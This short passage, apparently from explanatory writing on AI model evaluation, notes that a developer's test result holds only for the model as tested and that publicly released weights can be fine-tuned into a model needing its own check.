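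The result applies to the model as the developer tested it. If the weights are public, anyone can fine-tune them again, and the resulting model needs its own check.
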